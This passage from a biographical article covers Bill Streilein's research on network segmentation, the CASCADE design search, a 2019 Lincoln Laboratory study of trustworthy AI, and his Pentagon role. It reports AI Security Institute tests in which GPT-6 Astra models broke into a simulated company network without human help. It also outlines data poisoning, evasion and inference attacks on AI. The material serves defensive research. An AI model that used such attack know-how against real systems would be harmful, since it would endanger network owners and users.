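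On the undivided network, devices were available 85.2 per cent of the time, and the average delay was 9,030 time units, or about nine days. With four enclaves, availability rose to 96.8 per cent and the delay fell to 378 units, or about nine hours. The true difference may be larger, because the simulation stopped after 30 days and many missions on the undivided network never finished. Compared with the undivided network, all four designs with finer divisions shortened the delay, but two had slightly lower average availability.

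The second step was to search for a good design. *Automatic Generation of Cyber Architectures Optimized for Security, Cost, and Mission Performance*, by Wagner, Şahin and colleagues, with Streilein as last author, describes a prototype that is very probably CASCADE or an early version of it. Its purpose and method match the description in the talk. The prototype works as follows:

1. Start with a network design, such as a single enclave connected to the internet by 15 software services.
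2. Make a random change. Split or merge enclaves, add or remove a connection, or alter how often the defender patches software and cleans infected devices.
3. Simulate attacks on the new design and calculate its overall risk.
4. Keep the new design if its risk is lower. Sometimes keep it even if its risk is higher, so that the search doesn't get stuck, but do this less and less often.
5. Repeat, and return the best design found.

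This method is called simulated annealing, after the slow cooling of metal. The overall risk is

*R* = *w*₁ × *security risk* + *w*₂ × *cost* + *w*₃ × *mission disruption*.

Each term lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. Security risk is the average probability that an attacker is inside an enclave at any moment. Cost rises with the number of enclaves, and disruption rises with the frequency of patching and cleaning, since both take machines out of service. The researchers ran 66 experiments of 50 steps each, one for every combination of weights in steps of 0.1. The search found low-risk designs most easily when security had no weight, because leaving a network undivided costs little.

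Several of the simulation's rates came from published data on real flaws. A typical service acquired a new flaw every 65 days, and a patch arrived 25 days later at the earliest. Attackers needed an average of five days to write an exploit and, by the researchers' estimate, another five to use it. At these rates, an attacker had roughly a 70 per cent chance of getting through a flawed service before the patch arrived.

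The talk described CASCADE as measuring risk against an adaptive adversary, but the attacker in the paper is simpler. Exploits arrive at fixed average rates however the defender arranges the network, and nothing in the model learns as the 30 strategies did. The researchers also assumed the shapes of the cost and disruption formulas and chose their settings. The prototype can compare designs under those assumptions, but its experiments did not test whether the chosen designs work on a live network.

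CyMIA, the Cyber Machine Intelligent Assistant, would have made this kind of analysis available in ordinary language. It was to gather information about an organisation's mission, network and threats, combine it in a knowledge base and recommend a *course of action*, the military term for a response a decision-maker could choose. In Streilein's example, an operator asks how to protect the networks a mission depends on, and CyMIA recommends isolating the command-and-control network that is connected to a fire-control radar. The slides present this as a concept and give no test results. To answer this kind of question, CyMIA would need information on which computers the mission relies on, and Wagner and colleagues noted that many organisations don't know this.

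### If exploits become cheap

Platform rotation gives the defender time because new exploits are slow and expensive to develop. Recent tests of AI models cast doubt on whether this will last.

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which has no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. AISI found that the best model in April had completed a smaller, weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

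The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Finding new flaws in real products also remains harder than these results might suggest. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which included tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for its predecessor. It solved none of the challenges in the top category.

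AISI did not test a rotating platform or either of Wagner's models, so any link to the Lincoln Laboratory research is an inference. In the 2014 simulation, the fixed cycle stops working once the attacker has had time to write three exploits. If an exploit took 5 rounds instead of 25, it would stop working after about 15 rounds instead of 75. Rotation also has to be faster than the attack. A system that changed platforms once a day would leave time for a five-hour break-in on a single platform.

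Segmentation would lose some of its value too. If writing an exploit and using it each took half a day instead of five days, the attacker's chance of getting through a flawed service before the patch arrived would rise from about 70 to about 96 per cent. Installing patches sooner would not offset this increase, because the 25 days in the model is the time until a patch becomes available.

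## The 2019 study of trustworthy AI and the move to the Pentagon

AI also gives attackers a new target, because they can try to mislead a program that has learned to recognise malicious traffic. Streilein wrote about this danger in a study of AI for national security that he led with David Martinez and Nick Malyska. In the final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (Martinez, Malyska and colleagues, 2019), they described the parts of a complete AI system, explained what would make it trustworthy to military users and recommended where the government should invest.

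The director's office at Lincoln Laboratory asked for the study. The 18-member committee included Richard Lippmann, who worked on CHARIOT, and Cem Şahin, who worked on the network segmentation simulations. Each section carries an author's name, and Streilein's is on the one about cyber security, so his contribution is easier to identify than in most of his joint papers. The committee mainly reviewed existing work and planned future research, so most of its conclusions are expert judgements rather than experimental results.

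### From raw data to a decision

Martinez and colleagues described an AI system as a chain of four steps:

1. Sensors and other sources, such as satellites, network logs and social media, supply data.
2. Data conditioning turns the data into usable information by putting it in a common format, labelling it and marking gaps and errors.
3. Algorithms turn the information into knowledge, for example by classifying an object.
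4. Human-machine teaming turns the knowledge into insight for a user, who chooses a course of action.

If the task is to find a particular vehicle in satellite images, data conditioning prepares and labels the images, and the algorithm identifies each vehicle's make, model and colour. An analyst then weighs the result with other evidence and decides what to do. All these steps depend on computing hardware and on *robust AI*, the study's term for AI that its users can justifiably trust.

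The study was meant to make sponsors think about the whole chain, because an excellent algorithm is of little use if the rest of the system is poor. Malyska cited a common estimate that preparing data takes about 80 per cent of the effort in data analysis. A simple algorithm may be good enough. The study's example was weighted word counts followed by logistic regression, the method behind CHARIOT, which it described as very effective at reducing an analyst's workload.

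Companies were already spending about $30 billion a year on AI research, far more than the government. The study therefore advised the Department of Defense to adopt commercial techniques where it could and invest where its needs were different. *AI Study* (Martinez, 2019), a briefing on the study that September, listed some of the differences. Companies have plenty of labelled data, fast connections and users who tolerate mistakes, while military units have few labelled examples, unreliable connections and opponents who try to make the system fail.

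### When a person should decide

In Martinez and colleagues' scheme, whether a machine should act alone depends on how much confidence it deserves and how serious a mistake would be. A spam filter can run unsupervised because it is fairly reliable and a lost email seldom matters much. When confidence is low and a mistake would be serious, a person should decide.

Most military uses fall between these extremes. For these, the study recommended AI that assists people by sorting evidence or proposing courses of action, and leaves the final decision to a trained person. The main reason was that people could die if a system recommended the wrong course of action with high confidence.

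The scheme is harder to apply than it looks. One chart put driverless cars on the low-consequence side, along with advertising, although the text beside it discussed the March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The study used the crash to argue for investing in robust AI.

In computer security, Streilein expected attackers and defenders to automate until their machines fought each other faster than any person could react. A defender who insists on approving every response may then do so too late. Vijay Gadepally, who wrote the section on enabling technologies, suggested that authority could pass between person and machine as circumstances change. The authors did not explain who would set the conditions for this transfer or how anyone would test them.

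### What makes AI robust

Robust AI, as Gadepally described it, has five parts:

- explainability, so that users can learn why a system reached a result;
- metrics, to measure how well it works;
- verification and validation, to check that the software does what its designers intended and that the system performs as expected;
- security against physical and cyber attacks;
- compliance with policy, ethics and safety requirements, along with training for the people who use the system.

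Neural networks' decisions are hard to explain. A decision tree follows a series of explicit tests that a person can read, whereas a neural network combines many features in ways that don't correspond to recognisable steps. One remedy is to train a decision tree to imitate the network and show users the tree. The tree only approximates the network, though, so an analyst could be persuaded by a sensible explanation that doesn't match how the network made its decision.

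Engineers had good metrics for individual parts of a system, such as an algorithm's detection and false-alarm rates, but Gadepally found a major gap in metrics for the system as a whole. A more accurate classifier may not help a mission if the data arrive late or analysts ignore the alerts. The gap also weakens the scheme for deciding when a machine can act alone, which requires knowing how much confidence the whole system deserves. Very little research existed on verifying and validating neural networks.

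Malyska described two ways a system can do worse in the field than in development. Real operational data are usually messier than the data its developers used, and an opponent may be trying to mislead it. CHARIOT's lower accuracy on a website it had not trained on is a mild example of the first problem. Testers can measure that loss if they have access to operational data. Malyska warned that even with full access, they might not have rigorous tests for the effect of an opponent.

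### Streilein's chapter on cyber security

In his chapter of the study by Martinez and colleagues, Streilein returned to the five defensive tasks from his 2018 talk and matched each to methods that might help.

| Defender's task | Why it is hard | How AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| Identify what needs protection | A mission may depend on computers that nobody has listed | Infer the connections from network and business records |
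| Protect it | Attacks keep changing to get past protections | Predict which flaws attackers will exploit, so that defenders can fix those first |
| Detect attacks | There is too much data, much of it unstructured | Flag activity that departs from the normal pattern, at the risk of many false alarms |
| Respond | People have to choose among many possible responses | Simulate the outcomes and search for the best response |
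| Recover | Restoring a mission is slow and mostly manual | Recommend the solutions that work best |

The laboratory already had programs for some of these tasks. CHARIOT's government sponsor was testing it for operational use. Another program used descriptions of software flaws to predict which flaws attackers would exploit. It was more accurate than the raw scores of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard measure of how severe a flaw is.

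SICADA looked for counterfeit electronic parts, which an adversary might use to introduce malicious behaviour into a government system. Researchers recorded power and voltage signals from genuine parts in normal operation and used them to train a support vector machine classifier. The classifier then compared signals from suspect parts with those from genuine ones. Streilein described its accuracy as high and presented it as a way to choose which parts to investigate further.

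His first recommendation was to address the shortage of labelled data. Image recognition had improved quickly with help from ImageNet, a public collection that had grown to 15 million labelled pictures. The best error rate in its annual contest fell from 28 per cent in 2010 to about 3 per cent in 2016. Computer security had no comparable collection. Networks produce enormous amounts of data, but most of it is not labelled as malicious or harmless, and researchers still relied on test data from 1999.

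Newer collections could contain personal or commercially sensitive information, and researchers had to justify their need for the data and promise to delete it afterwards. These restrictions make it harder for others to repeat an experiment or compare methods on the same data. Missing labels were a problem in the tests of PTP, where Streilein and his co-authors had to count every site outside the blacklist as harmless.

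He also recommended that the laboratory adapt algorithms from universities and open-source projects, automate routine work such as sorting alerts, develop CASCADE for live operations, and make AI resistant to attack. He proposed CyMIA to combine several of these capabilities. Most of the chapter is about defence, but he also called for wider use of AI in offensive cyber operations.

The laboratory had a stake in this advice, because much of it was about work the laboratory could do. Still, the shortage of labelled data was a real obstacle, and the laboratory was well placed to help because it had access to government data.

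### Attacks on the AI itself

Streilein described three forms of *adversarial AI*, the deliberate disruption or deception of AI systems by an opponent:

- In data poisoning, the attacker adds wrongly or maliciously labelled examples to the training data, so that the algorithm learns the wrong lesson.
- In evasion, the attacker changes an input just enough for a trained model to misclassify it.
- In inference, the attacker tries many borderline inputs to find out where a model draws the line between classes.

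An attacker can combine these. Someone who has used inference to find the line between harmless and malicious traffic can then design an attack that stays just on the harmless side.

In a well-known experiment, researchers made an image classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign by putting a sticker on it. Gadepally gave this as an example of poisoning, but by Streilein's definitions it is evasion, because the sticker changed the input to a trained classifier, not its training data. Removing suspicious training examples can protect against poisoning, but it would not have prevented this error.

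Methods that resist evasion are often somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. Even a small loss of accuracy can make most of a security tool's alerts false. In the earlier example of 100,000 daily connections, about half of the alerts are genuine when the false-alarm rate is 0.01 per cent. If resistance to evasion raised that rate to 0.1 per cent, only about one in twelve would be genuine.

Streilein saw these attacks as part of his existing field. In his chapter, which came three years before he went to the Pentagon, he called adversarial learning "a particular type of cyber attack" and noted that some protections against it came from ordinary security research. One was differential privacy, which adds random noise so that results reveal little about any individual record.

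He also considered how to evaluate AI that outperforms people. One approach combines the judgements of several experts, for instance by majority vote. If three experts are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, but it is no better than a single expert if they all make the same mistakes. Streilein noted that such methods depend heavily on the experts' independence and the difficulty of the problem.

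### General AI and what has changed

Martinez and colleagues limited the study to *narrow AI*, which they defined as systems that perform tasks to augment human intelligence. They largely set aside *general AI*, which would have abilities across many kinds of task. In their investment plan, systems that could pick out relevant content would come within one or two years, and systems that supported groups of people and machines would come in three to four. They put the use of context at five years or more, because AI did not handle context well in 2019.

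The distinction between narrow and general AI is now much less useful for planning, because one large language model can do many jobs that used to need separate systems. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI Security Institute's simulated company network in 2026 were general-purpose. Large language models also learn mainly from unlabelled text, so a shortage of labelled data is less of a barrier to building a capable system than it was in 2019. Testers still need labelled data to measure detection and false-alarm rates.

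The 2019 concern with attacks on AI has become more pressing. A language model that reads documents and operates other software gives an attacker more ways to mislead it than a classifier with a fixed set of inputs does, and its mistakes can do more damage.

### The workshops

Streilein's official CDAO biography lists him as a chair of two academic workshop series: Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security (AICS), on using AI to protect computer systems, and Robust Artificial Intelligence System Assurance (RAISA), on making AI systems dependable. His 2019 chapter had covered both subjects.

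RAISA held a half-day workshop in February 2022 at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It followed an event at a European conference in 2020. In their call for papers, RAISA (2021), the organisers wrote that researchers were converging on ways to make individual models robust in specific scenarios, but that assuring a whole system throughout its life was much more complex.

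They asked for ways to find and reduce weaknesses at each stage, from sensing and data conditioning through training to human-machine teaming and operational use. These are almost the same stages as in the 2019 architecture. A system with five stages that each work correctly 95 per cent of the time works only about 77 per cent of the time overall, if failures are independent and any failure spoils the result. Testing only the model would miss most of these failures.

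In a real example from the later work on PTP, a single blacklisted page made Google's whole site-building service look malicious. The algorithm worked as its designers intended, and the error came from how the system had prepared the data.

The organisers also wanted to build assurance into DevSecOps, a way of developing software in which security checks continue through every update. A test before release cannot show how a system will perform after the data, the software or the attackers' tactics change.

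Another theme was how robustness affects fairness, privacy and explainability. Gadepally had argued that a model is harder to manipulate if it has to explain its decisions. But a detailed explanation could help an attacker find the boundary between classes, so improving one part of robust AI may weaken another.

The organisers' argument should not be credited to Streilein alone. He was a chair of the series, but the call has no named author, and *Proceedings of the Robust Artificial Intelligence System Assurance (RAISA) Workshop 2022* is credited to Brown and Dillman (2022).

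### Appointment at the Pentagon

The CDAO hired Streilein as its first chief technology officer in February 2022, according to MeriTalk. On 8 March its predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), announced that he had succeeded Nand Mulchandani, the JAIC's first chief technology officer.

The idea that Streilein's research led to his appointment is an inference. The best evidence for it is the announcement (JAIC, 2022), in which an unnamed colleague praised his research leadership in AI, cyber security, system resilience and biotechnology, and his understanding of how hard it is to introduce AI in a defence setting. The 2019 study had dealt with that difficulty at length, but the announcement did not mention the study or any particular paper.

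Streilein came to the Pentagon from the laboratory's biotechnology division, at least a year after leaving the cyber group. His overall experience in research and management probably counted in his favour, but there is no good evidence that any single project described here did.

### Data, language models and departure

As chief technology officer, Streilein spoke about practical barriers to using AI. *DOD, Partners Find Data Sharing Challenging* (Vergun, 2024) reports that, at an event in June 2024, he said sharing data with industry and foreign partners was "more of a policy challenge" than a technical one. Classification was a barrier, and officials were discussing which parts of a dataset needed special protection and which they could share as is. He also encouraged senior leaders to take courses in AI to make better decisions about adopting it.

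That summer he discussed language models with John Beieler, chief AI officer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *National Security AI Leaders Discuss Guiding Principles, Commitment to Ethical AI* (2024), a summary by the contractor Leidos, described the models as useful for low-consequence work, such as office tasks and updating old code. For more serious uses, the CDAO was developing a five-level scale to help operators understand a model's limitations. The approach resembles the 2019 scheme of confidence and consequence, but the summary does not show which speaker made the point or whether Streilein designed the scale.

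His departure became public on 19 August 2024. In a statement to Vincent (2024, *CDAO’s first tech chief Bill Streilein exits for academia*), the office's leaders credited him with establishing its chief technology office and shaping the department's thinking on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They also mentioned his influence on "scaffolding", the shared tools and infrastructure that AI projects need.

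Farewell statements are weak evidence of a person's influence, and this one named no specific decision. Other people led the work closest to these subjects. CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024) records that Navy Captain Xavier Lugo commanded Task Force Lima, the department's generative AI task force. Jane Pinelis was the first chief of AI assurance at both the JAIC and the CDAO, according to CSIS's *Jane Pinelis*.

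Streilein planned to return to Lincoln Laboratory at the end of the summer, and he did. Noblis (2025), which provides science and technology services to the federal government, hired him from there as its chief technology officer in October 2025. Its announcement described his last role at the laboratory as giving strategic guidance on adopting AI, mainly for biotechnology. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had made the CDAO report to its under secretary for research and engineering, as CDAO (2025) announced.

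At Noblis he leads technology strategy, laboratories and innovation programmes. He still held the post in June 2026, when George Mason University announced his appointment as an adviser to the dean of its Honors College (*Noblis CTO Bill Streilein Joins George Mason Honors College Advisory Board*, 2026).
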